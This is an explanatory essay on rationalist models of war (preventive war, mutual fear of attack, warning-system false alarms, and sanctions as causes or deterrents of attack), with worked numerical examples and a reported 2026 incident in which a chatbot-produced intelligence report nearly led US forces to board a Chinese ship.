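With *d* at 0.2 and a feared shift of 0.3, B attacks only if it thinks the chance that A is arming is above 83%. If the feared shift is 0.5, which nuclear weapons might bring about, the threshold falls to 50%. If B also thinks the war would do little damage, with *d* at 0.1, the threshold falls to 22%, so B may attack even when A is probably not arming. Debs and Monteiro reached a similar result in their fuller model, in which A's decision to arm and B's suspicion depend on each other. The more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming.

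They applied the argument to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration believed that Iraqi nuclear weapons would change the balance of power in the region, could not rule out a hidden programme, and expected to win easily. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The case fits the model, but it also fits a simpler account in which the administration overestimated *q* and badly underestimated *d*.

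### A laboratory test

Historical cases rarely show what leaders thought their odds were, but an experimenter can set the odds and tell everyone what they are. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) did this with students in Nanjing, China, in *Preventive Wars*.

In each of 20 rounds, a "rising" player offered a share of 10 tokens to a "declining" player, who either accepted it or fought. If the declining player accepted, the pair bargained over another 10 tokens. A fight at either stage cancelled all the offers, cost each player 5 tokens and gave the winner 20. In the baseline version, the declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight at the first stage but only a 30% chance at the second. Only the declining player could start a fight, so neither player had to fear a surprise attack.

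Fighting at once was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player could offer no more than 10 at the first stage and would have no reason to offer anything at the second, so a declining player who cared only about average winnings would fight at once. The researchers then changed one feature at a time, for a total of seven versions and 470 participants.

| Version | Prediction | Declining players who fought at the first stage |
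|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift: first-stage odds of 0.7 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player must keep its second-stage offer | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Same two players meet in all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 71.8% |

As the theory predicts, the students fought less when the shift was smaller, when the rising player could commit itself in advance and when war cost more. Also as predicted, the rising players offered little once they had become strong, averaging only about half a token at the second stage of the baseline version. They could announce a second-stage offer in advance, but a non-binding announcement did not affect whether the declining player fought.

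The split between war and peace was much less sharp than the theory predicted. Some declining players may have preferred a certain 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average. Others refused offers they should have accepted, apparently because they thought the offers were unfair. Among declining players who received the full 10 tokens at the first stage, 46.8% still fought in the baseline version, compared with 7.8% when fighting cost 9 tokens.

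Being able to make a binding promise helped less than one might expect, partly because rising players used this power badly. In 42% of cases they promised less than the total of 11 tokens that would have made peace worth accepting. At other times they promised more than they needed to. Rising players earned no more than in the baseline version, while declining players earned more.

The effect of messages is harder to explain with the theory. There was less fighting when players could chat for two minutes than when they could make binding promises, even though nothing they said in the chat was binding. Many pairs used the chat to agree on an even split at both stages, 5 tokens each time, and declining players accepted an opening offer of 5 far more often than in the baseline version. This is some evidence that people can keep bargains that self-interest alone would not sustain. But the students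 were playing for about ten dollars each, and a leader who feared losing a missile force might trust such an agreement less.

### Divided governments and mistaken ones

The models treat each state as a single person who weighs gains and losses. Fearon acknowledged that leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others suffer the losses are an important cause of real wars. Powell showed how this can happen even when both states would be better off with a settlement.

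Suppose A's government has an even chance of keeping power if it settles and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. Whoever is in power takes 90% of what A gets, and the opposition takes the rest. With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.2, A as a whole should accept any share above 0.4. But its government will accept no less than about 0.66, because if it settles, the opposition may take power and most of the benefits. B will concede no more than 0.6, so they fight. The opposition could prevent the war by promising to share generously if it took office, but the government has no reason to believe that promise.

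Another objection is that rivals often disagree about the odds. If A and B are each sure of winning, each expects 0.8 from war and no division can satisfy both. Fearon argued that they can't simply compare what they know and correct their estimates, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither can believe the other.

States that plan a surprise attack have an even stronger reason to keep quiet. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Russian leaders underrated the Japanese army. They would not have believed Japan if it had said its forces were good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made its plan less likely to work. Secrecy protected Japan's first strike, but it also kept Russia from seeing why it should compromise.

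Misjudgement may matter more than secrets, as Fearon conceded. If leaders reasoned as his model requires, they should sometimes conclude from an opponent's refusal to back down that it is militarily stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. Leaders often revised their view of how willing an opponent was to fight, but not their view of who would win.

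Powell thought that mistakes and secrets could not explain every war either. In the 1930s the British government was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. War became more likely as this uncertainty diminished. A few days before it began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. A model in which better information always leads to a settlement cannot easily explain this case, but a commitment problem can cause war even between states that understand each other perfectly.

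Erik Gartzke raised a different objection in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). He argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is then like explaining why a coin came up heads. The results from Nanjing give his view some support, because every player in the baseline version knew the odds and the costs exactly, yet the declining players fought only a little more than half the time. A government that knew *p*, *f*, *d* and Δ could use the conditions to tell which crises were most dangerous, but it still could not be sure which would end in war.

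## How mutual fear of attack can cause an attack

In the models of the last section, a state attacks because attacking offers it more than any settlement it can trust its rival to keep. A state that would much rather have peace may also attack, because it fears that its rival is about to. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) imagined going downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise at night and meeting an armed burglar. The burglar wants to leave, and the householder wants him to. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder wants to shoot, or because he thinks the householder thinks that he does, and so on without end. Either man may therefore shoot in self-defence, even though the other would have shot only for the same reason.

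The same problem can arise among partners. When the police close in on a gang, its members may be tempted to kill anyone who might talk, and those in danger may talk to save themselves.

### The belief at which attack becomes rational

Suppose states A and B each have missiles that can destroy many of the other's missiles on the ground. If neither attacks, neither loses anything. If only one attacks, it loses 30, because its rival retaliates with the missiles that survive, and the rival loses 100. If both attack, each loses 60. In the table, A's result comes first in each pair.

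| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −100, −30 |
| **A attacks** | −30, −100 | −60, −60 |

Let *q* be the chance, in A's judgement, that B will attack. If A attacks, it expects −30(1 − *q*) − 60*q* = −30 − 30*q*. If it holds back, it expects −100*q*. Attacking is better when

−30 − 30*q* > −100*q*, or equivalently *q* > 30/70.

A should therefore attack once it thinks B is more than about 43% likely to attack, even though A would never attack a rival it trusted. Schelling's general rule, given in a footnote, is that a state should attack when the odds of an enemy attack exceed the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from holding back by mistake. Here the first loss is 30 and the second is 100 − 60 = 40, so the threshold is odds of 30 to 40, or a probability of about 43%.

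The threshold is much higher when most of each side's missiles would survive a surprise attack. Suppose a side that strikes first loses 90, each side loses 95 if both strike, and a side that is struck first still loses 100. Attacking when B would have held back adds 90 to A's losses, while holding back when B attacks adds only 5, so A should attack only if it is at least about 95% sure that B will.

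Peace and war are both equilibria in this game, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −30 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets −60 by attacking and −100 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs. Both sides prefer peace, but a state that isn't sure its rival will hold back may find it safer to attack.

### Whether fear builds up or tips

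To see whether fear could grow through successive rounds of "he thinks we think he thinks", Schelling first gave each round a probability. Let *P*₁ be the chance that B simply wants to attack, *P*₂ the chance that B thinks A wants to, *P*₃ the chance that B thinks A thinks B wants to, and so on. The chance that B attacks is then

1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃)…

If each probability in the series were 5%, ten of them would already make the total 40%. But Schelling rejected this formulation because it gives no rule for deriving later probabilities from earlier ones. Each must be guessed separately, so the series continues only as long as someone keeps guessing.

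Schelling then tried a game in which each side has a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through either irrationality or an accident that launches its forces. Both sides know both chances. He also assumed that if both sides can see that mutual restraint is best for both, they will choose it. This assumption rules out a war that starts only because each side happens to expect one.

With the losses in the table, suppose each side has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake. A expects to lose 20 by holding back and 30 + 6 = 36 by attacking, so it holds back, and so does B. The chance of an attack by each side therefore stays at 20%. If B's chance of attacking by mistake is 50% instead, A expects to lose 50 by holding back and 45 by attacking, so it attacks. A's 20% chance of a mistaken attack would not be enough to make B attack, but B can work out that A will attack deliberately, so B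 attacks too.

Fear therefore either adds nothing to the original danger or makes war certain. With Schelling's payoffs the threshold is 50% rather than 43%, but the effect is the same. He found it again when the two sides took turns, with a chance of a mistaken attack at every move. A 5% chance at each of 14 moves gives a 51% chance of at least one mistaken attack, which would be enough for the side with the first move to attack at once. If the overall chance is below the threshold, neither side ever chooses to attack.

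In this model, a state can be better off without the power of surprise. Suppose again that B has a 50% chance of attacking by mistake, but A's forces are now so slow and visible that B would always see them coming. A then loses 60 if it attacks, whatever B does, and 50 if it holds back, so it holds back. B knows this and attacks only by mistake. Schelling concluded that a state might do well to visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise, or even to pay for the other side's warning system. He compared the two states to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

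Fear can grow gradually if people react to each other's fear without calculating. A frightened householder is more likely to shoot. The burglar sees this and becomes more nervous, which frightens the householder further. Suppose each man's chance of shooting is 5% plus half of the other's chance. Both chances then settle at 10%, twice what they would be if neither man reacted to the other. If each man's chance is 5% plus nine-tenths of the other's, they settle at 50%. If each man's chance is 5% plus all of the other's, both chances keep rising until somebody shoots.

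Schelling at first doubted that fear of attack could make a rational player more likely to attack without making it certain to, because such a player should choose either to shoot or not to. He suggested that a group that decides by vote could behave this way. Its members differ in how much danger they will tolerate, and chance absences can decide a close vote, so greater fear makes a vote for war more likely but not certain.

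### Imperfect warning

Mutual fear can also cause an attack through a warning system that sometimes fails. The system can miss a real attack, so that the country does nothing as it approaches, or it can give a false alarm, such as registering a seagull as a bomber, and set off an attack on a peaceful neighbour. A government can reduce both errors by spending more, but with a given system it can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. If it fears an attack, it will sensibly demand less evidence before it fires, which makes it more likely to fire by mistake.

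Suppose that in quiet times B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking each day. A's radar detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9%, so A should wait. In a crisis, the daily chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000. An alarm is then real about half the time, which is above A's 43% threshold, so A should fire. If A's forces could survive an attack, A should wait unless the daily chance of attack were above about 1.8%.

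If A fires whenever its alarm sounds, A's false alarms alone give B a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attacked on any day. If B's radar is like A's, that risk is enough reason for B to fire on its own alarms, and B's false alarms then give A the same reason to fire on its alarms. Each side's policy can therefore sustain the other's, even after the quarrel that began the crisis is over. If both sides instead waited for confirmation, neither would have a reason to start firing on alarms.

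Schelling worked out what two such governments would do under three assumptions. Under the first, each sees how the other has set its warning system and adjusts its own in response. The two settings may stabilize, with some extra danger on both sides, or each adjustment may provoke a larger one. But if one government's warning improves, the other gains less from attacking it by mistake and may become more cautious.

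Under his second assumption, each government understands the other's equipment but doesn't know how much evidence the other requires before firing. The two may end up at the same settings as before. Both would be safer if both made their systems less sensitive, because each protects itself against surprise in a way that exposes the other to attack on a false alarm.

Schelling's third assumption was that the two sides could bargain. If both were equally likely to attack on purpose and had to accept identical systems, the best bargain might be to have no warning systems. But this would fail if either side valued a successful surprise attack more than peace, because only the risk of detection would then deter it. Less drastic agreements would be hard to enforce, because an inspector who can count radars still can't see how long a general will wait to be sure an attack is real. War might be the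 first proof of a violation. Schelling thought the two sides might do better to improve each other's warning or to build forces that can't attack by surprise, although he noted that some improvements in warning would still leave both with more false alarms.

A third party increases the danger that two sides will attack each other out of fear. Two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building would be safer if both were slower to shoot, but the chance of meeting a burglar makes each reluctant to wait. The third party may also cause the alarm deliberately. Schelling cites Arthur Lee Burns, who studied how a mischievous state might provoke a war between two others with an attack that neither could trace.

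### How a small doubt can rule out peace

Schelling's calculating players know each other's payoffs and chances of error, but real governments know much less. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied two states that each decide whether to acquire new weapons without knowing how strongly the other is inclined to arm. Each state would almost certainly be happiest if neither armed, but would want to arm if it expected the other to. Each also has a small chance of preferring to arm whatever the other does. They found that, under some conditions, this small chance makes an arms race certain.

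A version of the attack game shows how this can happen. Suppose a state's loss from attacking a peaceful rival, which was 30 in the table, can be anything from −1 to 30, with all values equally likely. Each state knows its own loss but not its rival's. A state with a negative loss gains by attacking, so it always attacks. The chance of facing such a rival is 1 in 31, or about 3%.

That 3% is enough to make a state attack if its loss from attacking a peaceful rival is below about 1.3. Every state can work this out, so the chance of facing an attacker rises to about 8%. That is enough for states with a loss below 3.3 to attack, which raises the chance to 14%. Repeating the step raises it to 24% and then 43%, at which point even states with a loss of 30 will attack. War is then the only equilibrium, even though no one has fired yet and 97% of the possible rivals would prefer peace.

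Schelling looked for a "multiplier" of this kind among calculating players who decide for themselves, and found it only when he added imperfect warning. Here the multiplier comes from what each side doesn't know about the other. Baliga and Sjöström used the same word for it in the 2001 version of their paper. A small chance of an aggressive rival has this effect only if enough of the other possible rivals are nearly tempted to attack, so that each step in the reasoning adds more attackers. If the other 97% of possible rivals all stood to lose 30 from attacking, none of them would attack over a 3% risk, and peace could hold.

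Talk can stop fear from spreading. Baliga and Sjöström also let the two states exchange messages that are not binding and don't directly affect payoffs. If the chance that a state is aggressive is small enough, the game then has an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. The messages have to convey some information, because if every type of state sent the same one, neither side would learn anything about the other. An aggressive state also has good reason to call itself peaceful. Talk makes the peaceful outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two governments that ignore each other's messages are back in the original game. The Nanjing experiment is only weak evidence that talk calms mutual fear, because only one player in each pair could start a fight.

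### More weapons and unequal weapons

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, found that in their model, more destructive weapons make war less likely when both sides have the same information about their situation, because war would be more damaging. But when their information differs, adding weapons can make peace easier or harder to keep.

A state can have a predatory or a preemptive incentive to attack. The predatory incentive is what it gains by attacking a peaceful rival, and the preemptive incentive is the loss it avoids by striking first when a rival is going to attack it. A numerical example with three levels of armament shows why the difference matters.

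| Forces on both sides | Loss from striking first | Loss if both strike | Loss from being struck first | Attack is rational above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few missiles | 20 | 30 | 40 | 67% |
| More missiles, most of them vulnerable | 30 | 60 | 100 | 43% |
| Many missiles that would survive | 90 | 95 | 100 | 95% |

The loss from attacking a peaceful rival rises from 20 to 30 and then to 90, so a state that trusts its rival has less and less reason to attack. But in the second row the loss from waiting too long has grown even faster, so a state unsure of its rival is easier to frighten into attacking. An arms build-up can therefore take two rivals through a dangerous period on the way to a safer one. Whether they reach the safer period depends on what they build, because adding vulnerable missiles would not have the same effect.

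Chassang and Padró i Miquel also found that unequal strength can help keep the peace when each side is unsure of the other. Suppose A is much stronger. A would lose 30 by striking first, 35 if both struck and 40 if B struck first, so it should wait unless it is 86% sure of an attack. B would lose 80, 90 and 100 in the same cases, so it gains little by striking first and should wait unless it is 89% sure. In the equal pair in the second row, each side attacks once it is 43% sure the other will. But if A is so strong that it would gain from attacking a peaceful B, it will attack even if B holds back.

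An expected peacekeeping intervention may also reduce the incentive to attack first. If outsiders would step in soon enough to limit the victim's loss to 70 in the second row, the threshold would rise from 43% to 75%, because a side that waited and was attacked would lose less.

### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States because a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Missile crews went on alert, and fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly, which showed no attack.

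On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on high clouds for missile launches and reported one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the report false because he thought an American attack would begin with far more than five missiles and he didn't trust the new satellite system.

In both cases, people used evidence from a source other than the one that raised the alarm. In the crisis example above, an alarm meant a 50% chance of attack. If a second, independent radar that also detects 99% of attacks shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. Petrov also relied on his belief that a real attack would look different. Such a belief may be less reliable in a crisis, when officers are more inclined to believe the worst.

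*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a more recent mistake. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military, falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces began planning to intercept the ship.

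Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays further details from CNN. An analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

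The second use of AI made the report look more reliable without checking it. In the warning example, an official who believes that a source gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, when the true rate is one in 100, will think an alarm in a crisis is 50% likely to be real instead of 9%. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stressed that all of this happened under direct human supervision. A reviewer who doesn't know where a claim came from cannot easily provide the independent check that worked in 1979.

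The incident was less serious than the nuclear alarms in one respect, because nobody thought China was about to attack. The risk was that American troops would board a Chinese ship for no good reason and China would take this as the start of a larger military action. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how Beijing would have reacted. CNN's account also rests on four unnamed sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

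### How often leaders have reasoned this way

False alarms have been fairly common, but few wars have begun because one side feared an imminent attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three such wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Whether the First World War belongs on the list is open to dispute, given Fearon's doubts about how leaders reasoned in July 1914.

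Historians also disagree about whether Soviet leaders expected an attack in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet aircraft went on alert, and later accounts often say the two sides came close to war. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses the archives of former Warsaw Pact states to argue that they did not.

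Reiter's explanation is that attacking first does political damage, which can outweigh the military advantage. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's government learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff asked to strike first from the air, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she feared losing American support. The attack game can represent her choice. If striking first also makes A lose 50 in help from an ally, A loses 110 when both sides attack and only 100 when only B attacks. A should then hold back even if it is certain that B will attack.

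Preemptive wars have been rare, but that is less reassuring for rivals that can destroy each other's forces within half an hour. Few of the states in Reiter's count faced such an enemy, and Israel in 1973 expected to survive being attacked first. A government that expected to lose its missiles before it could use them might care much less about how its allies would react.

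## How sanctions change a target's incentive to attack

Golda Meir decided against a preemptive strike in 1973 because Israel risked losing American support. A sanctioned state may already have lost much of the trade and support that other countries could withdraw, which leaves it less reason to hold back. Sanctions can also weaken its army while it still has the means to attack, which gives it a reason to attack soon. On the other hand, sanctions can reassure the state that imposes them by containing the target, and the prospect of relief can give the target a reason to wait. A single embargo can have all these effects at once, so whether it makes war more or less likely depends on how strong each effect is.

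### Decline

Suppose A and B again dispute a province that yields benefits worth 1 a year. B has a 0.40 chance of winning a war now, and a war would destroy 0.15 of the benefits. A then bans sales of aircraft parts and machine tools to B. B's generals expect their chance of winning to fall to 0.15 as their air force wears out.

The condition for preventive war implies that a patient B attacks if this fall, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that would survive a war, exceeds the fraction the war would destroy. The fall is 0.25 and a war would destroy 0.15 of the prize, so the product is 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 and B attacks. B can expect 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34 a year from a war now, but A would accept a peace that gives B at most 0.2775 a year once B was weak. If A lifts enough of the ban to limit the fall to 0.15, the product is 0.1275, and B does better to wait. B is indifferent between attacking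 and waiting when the fall is about 0.18.

Damage that sanctions have yet to do drives B to attack. If the ban has already reduced B's chance of winning to 0.15 and won't reduce it further, B gains nothing by attacking this year rather than next, even if it is poor and bitter. The danger is therefore greatest between the announcement of sanctions and their full effect.

B has no reason to attack for fear of decline if the sanctions don't weaken it. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022), which funds research on violence, reports that sanctioned states can usually get the banned goods from third parties, and that sanctions succeed in only about 30% of cases. But some sanctions do cause damage. According to The Nation's review *Do Sanctions Work?*, the historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* that the League of Nations' sanctions were, if anything, too powerful, and could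 do real material harm to Italy, Germany and Japan. A leaky embargo may neither win concessions nor provoke a preventive war, but one strong enough to win concessions may also frighten the target.

### Lost trade

War usually cuts off trade between the two sides and disrupts their trade with everyone else. A state that has already lost this trade has less to lose by fighting. Suppose B expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.15. If a war would destroy 0.20 of the benefits, B compares 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 with 0.20 and waits. If half of that 0.20 is trade that A would stop when war began, and A has already stopped it through sanctions, a war would destroy only 0.10. B then compares 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135 with 0.10 and attacks, even though its army is no weaker than before.

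A's own lost trade matters too. The condition for war depends on the two sides' combined losses, because a state that would lose little by fighting will demand more once it is strong.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care more about the trade they expect than the trade they have. In his reply to three reviews of the book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*), he imagines two closed economies that each produce 100 units. Trade raises one economy's output to 110 but requires it to specialise, so its output would fall to 85 if its partner later cut it off. Its dependence is 25 units, the 10 it gained from trade plus the 15 it would lose in readjusting.

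Those 25 units give the state a reason to keep the peace only if it expects trade to continue, because a cut-off would take them away even if it stayed at peace. After a cut-off, it might climb back to 100 in five years, but by then its rivals could be at 115, 120 or 130. In Copeland's theory, then, a state that expects to lose trade also expects to decline, which makes the period before a cut-off dangerous as well as the period after it.

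Benjamin Fordham, one of the reviewers, found the point about expectations sensible but doubted the book's evidence for it. Copeland studied 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 that ended in great-power crises or wars, and claimed support for his theory in 86.7% of the cases. Fordham objected that this selection leaves out rivals that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96, where trade may have helped keep the peace. Another reviewer, Patrick Shea, pointed out that the statistical studies Copeland cited didn't measure expected trade. Copeland agreed that nobody can survey past leaders about their expectations, and said he relied on documents for that reason. Documents can show that leaders worried about losing trade, but not how often leaders with that worry kept the peace.

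*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes how economic pressure can lead even a rising state to attack. In the model, a weaker state, the challenger, decides how much to invest. A powerful state, the hegemon, then bargains over the proceeds and can take a further cut through tariffs or sanctions. Both would be better off if the hegemon could commit to leaving the challenger enough to make a large investment worthwhile. But once the challenger has invested, the hegemon gains by taking more. The challenger foresees this and invests less. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

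Suppose that investing an amount *I* yields 2√*I*. The best investment is 1, which yields 2 for a net gain of 1. In the model, the challenger keeps a share of any extra yield equal to its chance of winning a war. If that chance is 0.3, it invests only 0.09, which yields 0.6 for a net gain of 0.51. Under peace, the two states therefore lose 0.49 of the possible gain, which the winner of a war could recover by investing the full amount. If a war would cost the two states 0.2 in total, no settlement can prevent it. If the challenger's chance of winning is 0.6, it invests 0.36 and the loss under peace is only 0.16. This is less than the cost of war, so the two can settle.

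In the earlier models, a rising state waits because it will get better terms later. In this model, a challenger whose chance of winning is about to rise from 0.2 to 0.3 may attack anyway, because at 0.3 the hegemon could still squeeze it with sanctions. If it expected its chance to rise to 0.6, it would wait.

Monteiro and Debs apply the model to Japan in 1941 and to Germany's declaration of war on the United States that December. The German economy grew from 31% of the size of America's in 1929 to 43% in 1938, so Germany was weaker but rising. Hitler told the Reichstag in April 1939 that a people whose markets others boycotted would be "all the more willing to fight". But in 1928, years before Franklin Roosevelt took office, Hitler had already set out his plan to seize land in Eastern Europe. Two weeks before the Reichstag speech, Roosevelt had also held out the prospect of freer trade if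 Germany renounced conquest. Monteiro and Debs answer that the United States couldn't bind itself to generous terms, which is true but doesn't show that Hitler would have accepted a binding offer.

Their model also suggests that having little trade is fairly safe when each side controls large markets of its own, because neither can then do much to hold back the other's growth. This was true of the American and Soviet blocs during the Cold War, which traded little with each other. A sanctioned state with a large trading area of its own is in a similar position. International trade rules can also help if they make it costly for a powerful state to single out one member.

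Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, estimate how changes in trade affected the risk of war between Russia and Ukraine. For each year from 1995 to 2021, they calculate how much consumption each country would lose in a war like the one that began in 2022. They assume that the fighting would cost Ukraine about 31% of its GDP and Russia 0.16%, and that it would cut their trade with each other by 85% and with other countries by 15%. The two governments then bargain, but neither knows the other's full cost of war, so the bargaining can fail. The chance of peace is

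(*C*R + *C*U)² / η²,

up to a maximum of 1, where *C*R and *C*U are the losses Russia and Ukraine would suffer in a war and η measures the uncertainty. Mayer and colleagues set η so that peace was certain in 1995. They reason that all the parties then believed the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Ukraine received security assurances for joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

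Because the formula squares the combined losses, a 3% fall from their 1995 level lowers the chance of peace to 94%, the estimate for 2021. The chance fell mainly because Ukraine halved its imports from Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. This reduced what Ukraine would lose in a war by nearly two percentage points of its consumption, but it raised the chance of war by more than five points, because a less exposed Ukraine had less reason to make concessions. By the same estimates, the sanctions that Western countries imposed on Russia in 2014 had little effect on the risk.

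Mayer and colleagues then ask what would have happened if Western countries had threatened in 2021 to impose sanctions only if Russia invaded. With the sanctions imposed in 2022, the chance of peace rises to 97.5%. With the longer list in force by 2024, it rises to nearly 100%. But if the same sanctions apply whether or not Russia invades, the chance of peace falls slightly below 94%, because Russia would already have replaced Western goods with its own and would have less to lose.

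These estimates depend on Russian leaders believing the threat and expecting a war as costly as the one they got. A government that expected a quick victory would have expected smaller losses. Mayer and colleagues may also overstate how much the sanctions reduced trade. They treat their coefficient of −0.636 as a cut of about 64% in exports of the targeted goods, but in the logarithmic equation they report, it corresponds to about 47%. And since the chance of peace in their model is 94% even without the threat, the model cannot show that the threat would have prevented this particular war. The comparison between the two kinds of sanctions is probably sounder than any of the percentages.

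The province example shows the same difference. If B expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.15 and a war would destroy only 0.10 of the benefits, it attacks. Suppose A and its allies convincingly threaten to cut B's remaining trade if there is a war, which raises the share destroyed to 0.15. Attacking before its chances fall would then gain B only 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, which is less than the 0.15 the war would destroy, so B waits. A and its allies can't make this threat if they have already cut the trade.

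A target can also reduce its exposure in advance. *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which states spend resources on preparing for economic warfare. A likely target may stockpile raw materials or find new suppliers, though this means giving up some profitable trade. These preparations weaken the threat of sanctions and leave less trade for a war to destroy.

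Lost trade matters most when the attacker would otherwise lose fairly little in a war, such as a seizure of land that it expects to finish quickly. If B expects to lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation, losing another 10 in trade will hardly affect its decision.

### Containment

Decline and lost trade make B more willing to attack, but sanctions can make A less willing. McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, argue that sanctions can slow a rival's rise and so avoid a shift in power that would otherwise lead the sanctioning state to launch a preventive war. In their model, sanctions reduce both sides' consumption and shift military power toward the side that imposes them.

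Suppose B's chance of winning will rise from 0.40 to 0.70 if A does nothing, and war would again destroy 0.15 of the benefits. A is now the declining side and gains by attacking, since 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 is more than 0.15. The table shows what happens as A imposes harsher sanctions.

| Sanctions reduce B's later chance of winning by | B's chance goes from 0.40 to | Change × 0.85 | Who gains by attacking now |
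|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.255 | A |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.085 | Neither |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.085 | Neither |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.2125 | B |

To prevent an attack, sanctions must be strong enough to remove A's reason to attack but not so severe that they give B a reason. Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, which summarizes McCormack and Pascoe's article, describes the same dilemma and reports that moderate sanctions greatly reduced the chance of war in their model.

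The safe range may be narrower than the table suggests, because sanctions that slow B's army usually cut trade too. If the lost trade reduces what a war would destroy from 0.15 to 0.08, even a change of 0.10 in B's chance of winning gives one side a reason to attack, since 0.10 × 0.92 = 0.092, which is more than 0.08. A would gain by attacking if B's chance were going to rise to 0.50, and B would gain by attacking if its chance were going to fall to 0.30.

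The two governments may also disagree about what would have happened without sanctions. Suppose A expects B's chance of winning to rise from 0.40 to 0.70, and imposes sanctions that both governments agree will reduce it by 0.30. A thinks B's chance will now stay at 0.40 and stops considering war. But B expected its chance to stay at 0.40 without sanctions, so it thinks they will reduce it to 0.10. Since 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255, B attacks.

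McCormack and Pascoe also conclude that sanctions should be judged against what would have happened without them. If B's chance of winning rises from 0.40 to 0.50 under sanctions, the policy looks like a failure, but without it the chance might have reached 0.70 and A might have gone to war. This standard is reasonable but makes the argument hard to test, since a government can always claim that its sanctions prevented a war.

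One case is the American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran's forces relied on Western equipment and had to make do with poor replacement parts. According to Peace Science Digest, only 12 of Iran's original 500 helicopters still worked by the end of the war, and it had only 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered beforehand. The Digest's summary describes the sanctions as severe enough to weaken Iran but not enough to make it attack. The figures are good evidence that sanctions can wear down an army, but weaker evidence that these sanctions were set at the right level, because Iran was already fighting Iraq and had strong reason to avoid a second war.

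The same summary, written before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, suggests that the sanctions imposed after the seizure of Crimea had so far helped prevent a large escalation. That may have been right at the time, but the invasion shows that such success can be temporary.

### Relief

In the decline example, B attacks if its chance of winning will fall by 0.25 but waits if relief limits the fall to 0.15. A promise of relief can therefore prevent a war, if B believes it. If B must make a final decision now, it does better to wait only if it thinks relief has more than about a 74% chance of coming and lasting. At 74%, its expected fall is 0.74 × 0.15 + 0.26 × 0.25 = 0.176, just below the break-even point.

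This assumes that B gives up nothing of military value in return. If A demands the missile base, and losing it would reduce B's chance of winning by another 0.05, that chance falls by a total of 0.20 even with full relief. Since 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17 is still more than 0.15, B attacks even if it trusts A completely.

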